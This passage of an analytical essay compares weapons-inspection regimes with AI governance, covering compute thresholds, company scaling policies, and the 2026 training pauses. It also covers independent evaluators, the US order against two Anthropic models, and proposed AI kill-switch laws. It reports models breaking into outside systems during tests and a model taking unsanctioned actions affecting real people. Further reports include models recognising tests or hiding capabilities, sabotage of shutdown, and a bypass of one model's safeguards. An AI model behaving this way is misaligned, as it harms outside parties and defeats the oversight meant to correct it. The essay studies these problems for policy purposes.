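In any case, the findings came too late to guide a military response. The team's first report, in April 2020, blamed Syria's air force for the Ltamenah attacks three years earlier. The OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and resolve 19 open questions about its original declaration. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021, more than four years after the attacks, OPCW members suspended its voting rights and barred it from holding OPCW office (Al-Bab, 2025).

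### The dissent over Douma

The team's January 2023 report on Douma found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two cylinders of chlorine on apartment buildings, killing 43 people. By then the case had become the most bitter dispute in the OPCW's history.

Two inspectors who had worked on the original investigation disagreed with its conclusions, and their objections leaked in 2019. One of them, Ian Henderson, argued in an engineering assessment that someone had more likely placed the cylinders by hand than dropped them from the air. The dissenters also doubted that chlorine could have killed so many people so quickly, since the gas has a strong smell and victims usually try to escape. Syria and Russia used these objections to argue that rebels had staged the scene.

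The OPCW replied in 2020 that the two men had not seen all the later evidence and had broken its confidentiality rules. The breach of confidentiality is irrelevant to whether they were right. The 2023 investigation addressed that question. Investigators examined 70 samples and 66 witness statements, and simulated the cylinders' fall and the spread of the gas. They also considered the theory that someone had staged the attack, and found no solid evidence for it.

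Their evidence is stronger than that of the dissenters, who had much less of it. But the OPCW could have limited the damage by publishing the competing engineering calculations side by side in 2019. Many people had already made up their minds when the full answer appeared.

### What turned up after Assad

After Assad fell in December 2024, the new government began letting inspectors into sites that his government had never declared. In May 2026 they found more than 70 undeclared rockets and bombs, along with ingredients for sarin, according to The New Arab's *Remnants of Assad's chemical weapons program recovered*. Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that some of the rockets are of the type used in Ghouta. Syria had declared 26 sites in 2013, and the OPCW now suspects about 100 more, according to Newsday.

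The cleanup has been slow. Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reports that Syrian authorities had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs by September, the first such destruction since 2014.

These finds weaken the favorable verdict on the 2013 deal without overturning it. Inspectors verified the destruction of the 1,300 tons Syria declared, and the weapons found so far are few by comparison. But Syria had kept some of the most useful part of its arsenal, and its forces could still make sarin in 2017. The Security Council had ordered Syria to admit inspectors to any site, but that access was of limited use while they did not know where to look.

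Syria has given the OPCW about 100,000 documents on the deposed government's chemical program, according to a Syrian state news agency report, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime's chemical program* (Jeles, 2026). The documents might help answer open questions, including who ordered the Ghouta attack. Neither the joint UN-OPCW team nor its successor has ever ruled on that attack.

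## Compute and capability thresholds in AI law and company policy

Governments that want to regulate frontier AI have the same difficulty as nuclear inspectors, because they fear an ability but need something they can measure. The European Union and California count the arithmetic operations used to train a model, known as training compute. AI companies describe dangerous abilities in their safety policies and test their models for them. Compute is easy to measure but is a poor guide to what a model can do. Tests measure dangerous abilities more directly, but experts often disagree about what the results mean.

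### Counting operations

For a language model, training compute is roughly

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data. The developer chooses both before training starts. A model with 200 billion parameters and 8.3 trillion tokens of data needs about 10²⁵ operations. Later stages, such as rewarding the model for solving problems, add to the total.

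Outsiders can make a cruder estimate from the hardware. If 10,000 chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, they reach 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days and 10²⁶ in about 290. A regulator could therefore learn that a developer will cross a compute threshold weeks or months before the model exists, earlier than any test of the finished model would allow. But the regulator mostly has to rely on the developer's own figure, because nobody inspects chips the way the IAEA weighs uranium.

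The two laws use different numbers and attach different duties to them.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Effect of crossing it | The law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm across the EU | The model counts as a "frontier model" |
| Main duties | Notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | Publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days; developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it |
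| Who can reclassify a model | The Commission, in either direction | Nobody, unless the legislature changes the definition |
| Maximum fine | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

The European compute threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A developer whose model exceeds it can argue that the model exceptionally poses no such risk, but the duties apply unless the Commission agrees. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, and can change the threshold. The AI Act therefore has both an arbiter for disputes and a default rule. In California, a state department will recommend new definitions to the legislature each year from 2027, but no official can bring a particular model under the law on the ground that it turned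 out to be dangerous.

Neither law requires a developer to stop at the threshold. The Commission can restrict or recall a model that poses a serious risk, but SB 53 gives California no such power. The US government used export controls when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that legislators may lock in bad rules if they act too early and leave the public exposed if they wait, so SB 53 makes companies disclose evidence that later laws can use. New York and Illinois have similar frameworks. A compute threshold works fairly well for triggering disclosure, because a needless report does little harm.

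### How a model can get under the number

The difficulty is that the same ability can take very different amounts of compute. Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and the model can break into a certain well-defended computer system in 3 percent of attempts. The figures are invented, but developers use all three methods described below.

| Version | Training compute | Above 10²⁵? | Chance of breaking in |
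| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 2 × 10²⁵ | Yes | 3% |
| New model two years later, with better algorithms | 5 × 10²⁴ | No | 3% |
| Smaller model that learned from a stronger one | 10²⁴ | No | 3% |
| The same smaller model, with 100 attempts | 10²⁴ | No | 95% |

The second row assumes that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability each year. The third uses distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a stronger model's answers. The AI Act's preamble counts the computation used to produce this training data, but does not mention the much larger amount used to train the stronger model. In the last row, the attacker uses more computation when running the model. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. Repeated attempts work well for hacking because the attacker can easily tell which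 one succeeded.

The most dangerous version in the table used a twentieth of the original's training compute, and only a decision by the Commission would bring it under the EU's rules. The fixed threshold will also produce more false alarms as chips get cheaper and more developers cross 10²⁵ with models far behind the frontier.

The nuclear significant quantity has a milder form of this weakness, since skilled designers need less material. But the skill needed to build a bomb has changed slowly since 1945, while an AI threshold can become outdated within a year or two. Compute is best treated as Moore treats the significant quantity, as a way to decide whom to inspect, and is a poor basis for deciding that a model is dangerous.

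### From test results to a decision

Company policies base their capability thresholds on dangerous things that a model must not be able to do without stronger safeguards. One of the thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that such company frameworks became a foundation for SB 53 and the EU AI Act. Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined for breaking its own published framework, but it may change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

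The laws leave the method of measurement largely to the companies. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code of practice for the AI Act calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and that experts have not agreed on what the state of the art is. Nuclear and aerospace engineers can list most of the ways a reactor or an aircraft might fail and estimate the probability of each, but nobody can do this for a general-purpose model that people use for almost anything.

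At Anthropic, specialists test a model and draft an assessment, and separate reviewers look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to proceed. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust usually learn of the decision afterwards.

The most important choice is what to do when the results are unclear. From October 2024, Anthropic required an affirmative case that a model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold. In May 2025, it could no longer make that case for Claude Opus 4 on chemical and biological weapons. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold, but it released the model with the stronger safeguards. In July, OpenAI reasoned similarly when it released ChatGPT agent with its safeguards for "High" biological capability.

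This "cannot rule out" rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, as Article 19 of the standard safeguards agreement in effect puts it on a state whose nuclear material the IAEA cannot verify. The rule is sensible when the response does little harm. If missing a threshold crossing would do 49 times as much harm as needless safeguards, the test for applying safeguards, *p* > *F* / (*F* + *L*), is met at any probability above 2 percent. The rule would be much harder to defend if the response were a forced shutdown, because a developer can almost never prove that a model lacks an ability.

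### Anthropic removes its pause

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, required the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Semafor describes this as a "binary trigger". The version that took effect on February 24, 2026 removed this requirement.

Anthropic's reason was that overall risk depends on every developer. If one company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish a risk report every three to six months. It also turned the stricter measures, which it said it could not commit to following alone, into recommendations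 for the whole industry.

The new policy still promises a delay in two situations, both involving what it calls "highly capable" models. If Anthropic has or is about to have such a model and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

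Under these conditions, uncertainty about competitors lets development continue, whereas in 2025 uncertainty about a model led to stronger safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. A company usually knows less about a rival's unreleased models than the IAEA knew about Iran's uranium before the bombing, so either condition may be very hard to meet.

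Anthropic's argument is serious, because a unilateral pause could let a less careful developer take the lead. The old promise was also weaker than it looked, since Anthropic could withdraw it, and did so before having to act on it. The company issued three further versions of the policy by the end of May.

### The training pauses of summer 2026

Within months, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training without waiting for anyone else. The best account of OpenAI's decision is its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) had disclosed an earlier, smaller incident, in which staff lost access to an internal model that worked on long tasks after it failed in ways the company's tests had not caught.

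Two events led to the larger slowdown. During an internal test, several OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Separately, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it was developing, might meet the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its safety framework. The April 2025 version of that framework called for OpenAI to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

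OpenAI's response came in several parts:

- Immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then let each kind of work resume once it judged the work safe.
- It paused reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards models for completing tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In that time it secured its research systems and extended its monitoring.
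- It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which was still on hold on August 18.
- Much of the other work on Astra also remained paused until it could move to more secure systems, although some training continued.

The break-in probably prompted the two-week pause. The pause was apparently over by August 18, so it must have begun by about August 4, before August 7, the date OpenAI gives for its finding about Astra. OpenAI itself decided when to stop and when to resume, and in its post it didn't say who made those decisions or name a test that the models had to pass before it resumed. In November it said that outsiders would examine its "largest reinforcement learning run to date", but it didn't make clear whether this was the run it had held back.

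Anthropic's pause followed two incidents reported in late July. In one, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with its usual safeguards off and internet access deliberately on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company then paused training of unreleased models for several weeks.

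As in Syria, an act prompted the response when concern about a capability had not. Nobody seriously disputed that the break-ins had happened. The drawback is that the response came only after other organizations had been broken into. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee whom Nolan quotes, called the pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

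OpenAI did create one trigger that is more predictable. An automated system now monitors the company's more capable models during training and testing, looking for signs of unauthorized access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. If it flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are "expected to pause the activity". This rule has a proxy, an arbiter, a deadline and a default that favors stopping. The monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computation it covers. However, the rule pauses only the flagged activity at a single company, and outsiders cannot see whether staff follow it.

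### Why test results do not settle the matter

A test can miss an ability because the testers did not draw it out, a problem known as under-elicitation. In the hacking example above, a tester who allows one attempt will greatly underestimate what an attacker can do with 100. OpenAI tries to reduce this error by testing capabilities at a model's maximum reasoning effort, which is meant to give an upper bound. But the result also depends on the testers' tools and imagination, so a later user with better tools or ideas may exceed that bound.

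Even a single test can give very different results depending on how the testers score it. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tried to measure how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, and reported that the result "depends heavily" on how it detected and treated some of the runs.

Another difficulty is that tests saturate. Suppose that biology experts average 60 percent on an exam and successive models score 40, 70 and 97. The score of 40 is decent evidence that the first model is below the threshold. By the time a model scores 97, the exam can no longer provide such evidence, but the score doesn't show that the model could help a novice through months of laboratory work. Testers can write a harder exam, but it may soon saturate too. In its February policy, Anthropic concedes that it cannot specify in detail which evaluations will show that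 a model has crossed a threshold.

People with the same evidence can reach different conclusions about whether a model has crossed a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated AI research. This resembles the argument over whether Pakistan "possessed" a bomb, except that METR had no stake in the answer.

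The newest problem is that models often suspect they are being tested, which matters most for tests of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model would misbehave if it thought nobody was checking, and that a test it cannot recognize would expose such a model 90 percent of the time. Passing that test lowers the probability from 10 percent to about 1 percent. If the model recognizes the test nine times in ten and behaves well whenever it does, the test is nearly worthless, because a pass lowers the probability only to about 9 percent.

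That calculation assumes the worst case, because a model can suspect it is being tested without changing its behavior. Anthropic has looked for such changes by examining its models' internal activity as well as their words. It found that test awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

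It is not obvious how a model's belief that it is in a test or simulation will affect its behavior. In the AISI incident, Mythos 5 kept assuming that it was in a simulation even after it saw evidence that it was on the live internet, and that belief seems to have made its behavior worse. For capability thresholds, the main worry is the opposite: a model might deliberately score badly on a test of a dangerous ability. Monitoring models while they work is only a partial substitute for testing them. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on December 2, reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening.

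### Assessors inside the companies

One remedy is to let outsiders see more than test results. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests AI models for deception, wanted outside evaluators to have the same access as the developer's employees.

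Both companies moved in that direction in the autumn. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a six-person team from METR. The team has company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff. Anthropic compared the team to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

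A month later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups with more limited assignments.

| Group | What it examines at OpenAI | Team or duration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert safeguards, and whether monitors would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehavior in the largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's monitors missed | |
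| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers | |

These arrangements address some of the measurement problems. An assessor with access to training records can look for misbehavior that occurred outside tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of the tests, which might show where OpenAI has failed to draw out a capability.

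Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the program falls short of the promise. For instance, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may also ask for redactions of confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits publicly as essential to the deal. This is an improvement on June, when OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

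Even a candid assessor may be unable to show outsiders why it reached its conclusion. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which appeared in November, Anthropic had broader redaction rights, covering any non-public information. METR could freely share its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. That concern is reasonable, since details that show how close a model is to a threshold may also help a rival reach it. But a skeptical government would have to trust METR's judgment, much as outsiders had to trust the American intercepts after Ghouta.

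The assessors also cannot order anyone to stop, and unlike IAEA inspectors, they have no Board of Governors to report to. When METR thought Anthropic might have crossed its early-warning threshold, no outside body had to rule on the disagreement, and Anthropic's policy leaves the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The assessors work at the companies' invitation, and the Apollo and Transluce assignments will end within months unless OpenAI agrees to extend them.

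## The June 2026 US order against two Anthropic models

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. Within hours, the company switched off both models for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the order as the government's first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The controls lasted until June 30.

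Anthropic let only selected organizations use Mythos 5 because it feared that others might misuse the model's hacking skills. Fable 5, a more limited version of Mythos 5 with safeguards against such misuse, had gone on general release earlier that week.

### Eighteen days in June

On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order on testing advanced AI. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that the order called for a framework under which the government could vet models for up to a month before release. Participation was voluntary, and the order disclaimed any licensing requirement. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), an earlier version had reportedly allowed 90 days, but companies lobbied against it.

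On June 10 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable. He also wanted protection against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions.

By then, or very soon after, a researcher at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the warning to the administration, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12.

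Two weeks later, on June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let selected American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again, and the permission covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was back on general release the next day.

### A cyber weapon or a minor flaw

Sacks said the flaw enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and called the export controls a reluctant last resort. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior official who blamed the company's response to the warning, saying it had damaged the government's trust.

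Anthropic gave a different account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor, already known software vulnerabilities, and that rival models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find them without any bypass. Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AISI and others had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal bypass, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

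Outsiders could not settle this because they had no access to the demonstration. The officials' case had some strength. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate. Anthropic had also treated Mythos 5's abilities as too dangerous for general release, so any failure of Fable 5's safeguards was a reasonable worry. But the government could have checked Anthropic's comparison with rival models by giving GPT-5.5 the same task, and if it did, it did not publish the result.

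Some critics suspected that the real motive was political. In February the Department of War had labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the two were still in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking skills. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who called the order a significant escalation in the politicization of AI but thought Anthropic's own warnings had invited such controls.

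Some evidence suggests that the government was pursuing a vendetta against Anthropic, but it is not strong. The warning came from one of Anthropic's backers, and within two weeks the government also asked OpenAI to hold back a model. Still, a government in a legal fight with a company is poorly placed to judge that company's product, much as Reagan was poorly placed to judge whether Pakistan had a bomb.

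### What was the milestone, and what was the proxy?

The government never published a clear account of the danger it wanted to prevent. Sacks's remarks suggest it feared that anyone who got past the safeguards could launch serious cyberattacks. The letter, which Bloomberg published on June 16, suggests a narrower concern. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries including Russia, China and Venezuela, but didn't explain what those users might do with the models.

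In practice, the order used one demonstrated bypass as its proxy, which is weak because nearly every model would meet it. Anthropic said that all safeguards in the industry are vulnerable to narrow bypasses, and that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases. Reddie, who has no stake in the company, agrees that nobody can currently build a useful frontier model that is impossible to misuse.

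Suppose that 5 percent of new models have a safeguard failure serious enough to justify withdrawal. Expert testers find some bypass in all of those models, and in 95 percent of the others. Finding one then raises the probability of a serious failure only from 5 percent to

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 5.2 percent.

A better test would be whether the model, once its safeguards are bypassed, can do harm that rival public models cannot. If 90 percent of the serious failures and 10 percent of the others met that test, a positive result would raise the probability of a serious failure to about 32 percent. A government that thought a missed danger four times as harmful as a needless shutdown could reasonably act on that result, because its threshold for acting would be only 20 percent. The figures are invented, but they show why the comparison with GPT-5.5 mattered more than whether a bypass existed.

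### One department as investigator and judge

The Commerce Department weighed the evidence, decided how much was enough, and issued the order. It did not publish a standard for that decision and may not have had one. Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence. The department did not need an outside assessor to confirm its finding, although AISI and several private groups had just tested the same safeguards.

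Anthropic could argue its case with officials, and evidently did, but it had no independent body to appeal to before the order took effect. Another company, Legion Legaltech, filed a lawsuit on June 23, a week before the controls ended.

By Sacks's account, the government went straight from a private request to a ban. It could have tried something in between. Anthropic was keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to detect attempts to get around the safeguards, and the government could have asked for a search of those records to see whether anyone had exploited the flaw. It could also have asked Anthropic to restrict the model's work on software security while both sides examined the evidence. Officials might reply that an attacker could do great damage in the meantime, but that assumes the flaw was as serious as they believed.

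### Why an order about foreigners shut out Americans

The department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a license for a particular export. The requirement applies immediately, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific buyers in China. A chipmaker knows its buyers and can refuse to ship to one of them.

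Anthropic had hundreds of millions of users and no reliable way to sort them by nationality. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, other than lawful permanent residents. Even a nationality check that was right 99 percent of the time would misjudge two million people out of 200 million. Switching the models off for everyone was the only safe way to comply. Reddie adds that the shutdown may have helped Anthropic politically, because it made the order's effects impossible to ignore.

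The order was also too narrow. If Anthropic had been able to identify foreigners and block only them, an American criminal could have kept using the model with the flaw unrepaired. But it also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, some of whom may have been needed to fix the flaw.

Allied governments and companies also lost access. The European Union had negotiated for weeks to use Mythos 5 and lost it within days. Some allies were already relying on Anthropic's models to find weaknesses in critical systems, so the order weakened some of the defenses it was meant to protect. A week earlier, the president had insisted in a memorandum that no company should be able to disable AI that American national security staff depend on. Just Security points out that the US government then made Anthropic cut off America's allies in much the same way.

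The government used an export rule partly because it had given up the alternatives. In January 2025 Trump rescinded a Biden order under which the Commerce Department was to collect developers' safety test results. In May 2025 the department dropped a rule that put model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on the export control list. The new testing framework was voluntary. The Institute for Law & AI argues that even if the decision was justified, it is a serious problem that officials had to improvise with powers designed for other purposes.

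### Is using a model an "export"?

Export law covers technical information as well as goods. Under its "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Giving a foreign engineer a copy of a model's weights would probably qualify. But most users send questions to a server and get answers without ever receiving the weights.

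The government has two main arguments that this is still an export. One is that some answers could be controlled technology, for instance if they contain information needed to develop equipment for cyberattacks. The other is that a rival can use a model's answers to train its own model (distillation), so access gives away part of the technology. Anthropic itself has complained that foreign laboratories copy its models this way.

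There are good replies to both. The letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any dangerous answers. The Commerce Department has said that potential access to a technology is not a release of it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The deemed export rule also excludes the machine-readable form of software, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct the original code from it. Distillation is a similarly laborious way of extracting a technology. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if the law already covered it.

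On June 15, before the letter was public, Rozenshtein called the legal framework at least plausible. Harvard Law Review, in an essay that examines the letter's citations, found its legal basis "novel and uncertain". That assessment looks right for ordinary users. The government's position is much stronger for employees who handle the weights, but they were a tiny share of the people affected.

### What ended the ban

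The June 12 letter gave no details of the concern, so Anthropic had no stated condition to meet. The June 26 letter said "appropriate safeguards are in place" for trusted partners to use Mythos 5, but the passages Reddie quotes don't explain what those safeguards were or what had been missing two weeks earlier. Chatham House reports no condition for the final lifting of the order.

Mythos 5, the more dangerous model, came back first. It was easier to restore because its protection depended on knowing who the users were, and Lutnick could approve them by name. Fable 5 was open to users nobody had vetted, so its protection depended on the disputed safeguards. Its return on July 1 suggests that officials had come to accept those safeguards, but no published finding explains why. Anthropic may have repaired the flaw, persuaded the government that it was minor, or benefited from a political decision.

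The order was at least easy to reverse. Lutnick ended it with a letter, whereas the restored UN sanctions on Iran are much harder to lift. A false alarm does less harm if the government can correct it in 18 days, but the same discretion would let the government reimpose the ban just as suddenly.

### From an order to a request

In late June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to "a small group of trusted partners", reportedly at the government's request. Intervening before general release does less harm than a recall because customers don't yet depend on the model. OpenAI was formally free to refuse, but it had just seen the government issue an order against two Anthropic models.

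The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release details of its testing framework. A Lawfare analysis from October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, concluded that the arrangement works as a licensing system in practice, despite the disclaimer in the executive order. The test questions should stay secret because developers could otherwise train their models to pass, but that doesn't justify withholding who decides, how long they have, or how a company can appeal.

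Controlling the release of models also does nothing to slow development inside the companies, as Chatham House notes. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July were still in internal testing.

### Proposals for emergency powers

Lawmakers responded to the June order and the summer's break-ins with proposals for powers designed for AI. None had become law by early December.

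| Proposal in 2026 | Who would decide | What would trigger the power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Kill Switch Act, July | Homeland Security Department | An AI system that could cause catastrophic harm |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October | A judge in Washington, D.C. | An imminent threat of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage |
| California recommendations, November | State officials | An emergency in which the company refuses to contain its system |
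| SAFE AI Act, outlined in November | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | A "serious and immediate danger" |
| MONITOR Act, December | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | None needed, because advanced models would require approval before release |

In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe a revised FRONTIER Act, which would also create a Commerce Department regulator able to block dangerous models. They note that the MONITOR Act would in effect write the administration's current approach into law.

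Anthropic's draft, as described in The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), has the clearest numbers and the most independent arbiter. If the evidence was only a few minor, known vulnerabilities, as Anthropic said, the draft would probably have prevented the June order, because such vulnerabilities do not threaten 50 lives. If the government had evidence of a more serious danger, it could have shown that evidence to the judge.

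The draft's weakness is the word "imminent". Suppose a model has a 2 percent chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected loss is $2 billion, twice the draft's figure, but a judge might well decide that a harm with a 2 percent chance is not imminent. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that the draft arguably makes it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. He has a point about risks of this kind, although the present power is broad mainly because nobody has defined its limits.

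The SAFE AI Act's sponsors chose looser wording. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) proposes immediate shutdowns "in an emergency" and a power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that both triggers rely on judgment rather than measurement, so whoever holds the power would have to decide what they mean under pressure. In June, Sacks could have called Fable 5's flaw a serious and immediate danger, and Anthropic could have denied it, without either misusing the words.

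The shutdown power in California's plan would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). Like North Korea's refusal to admit inspectors in 1993, a company's refusal is easy to establish. This condition also gives the company a chance to act before the state does. But a company may refuse because it honestly believes the danger is small, as Anthropic apparently did, so officials would still need evidence about the danger itself.

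The AI Kill Switch Act comes closest to defining events that an outsider could check, though it attaches them to a duty to report. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) explains that Homeland Security would consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence before ordering emergency action. Tom's Hardware lists the incidents that developers would have to report within 15 days:

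- unintended conduct by a model that kills ten or more people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down
- concealment of a capability from monitoring
- a loss of control over the model

Investigators could often establish from computer records that a model sabotaged a shutdown, without having to forecast a catastrophe. Concealment is harder to establish, because a model that hides an ability well leaves little to report. California gives developers 15 days to report critical incidents, which is a long time if the emergency power depends on those reports. The state's panel wants to cut the deadline to 48 hours.

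## Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project

A kill-switch law would let a government shut down AI models built by companies it regulates, but not projects in other countries. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect governments to turn to sabotage against those projects. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that makes an "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" must expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

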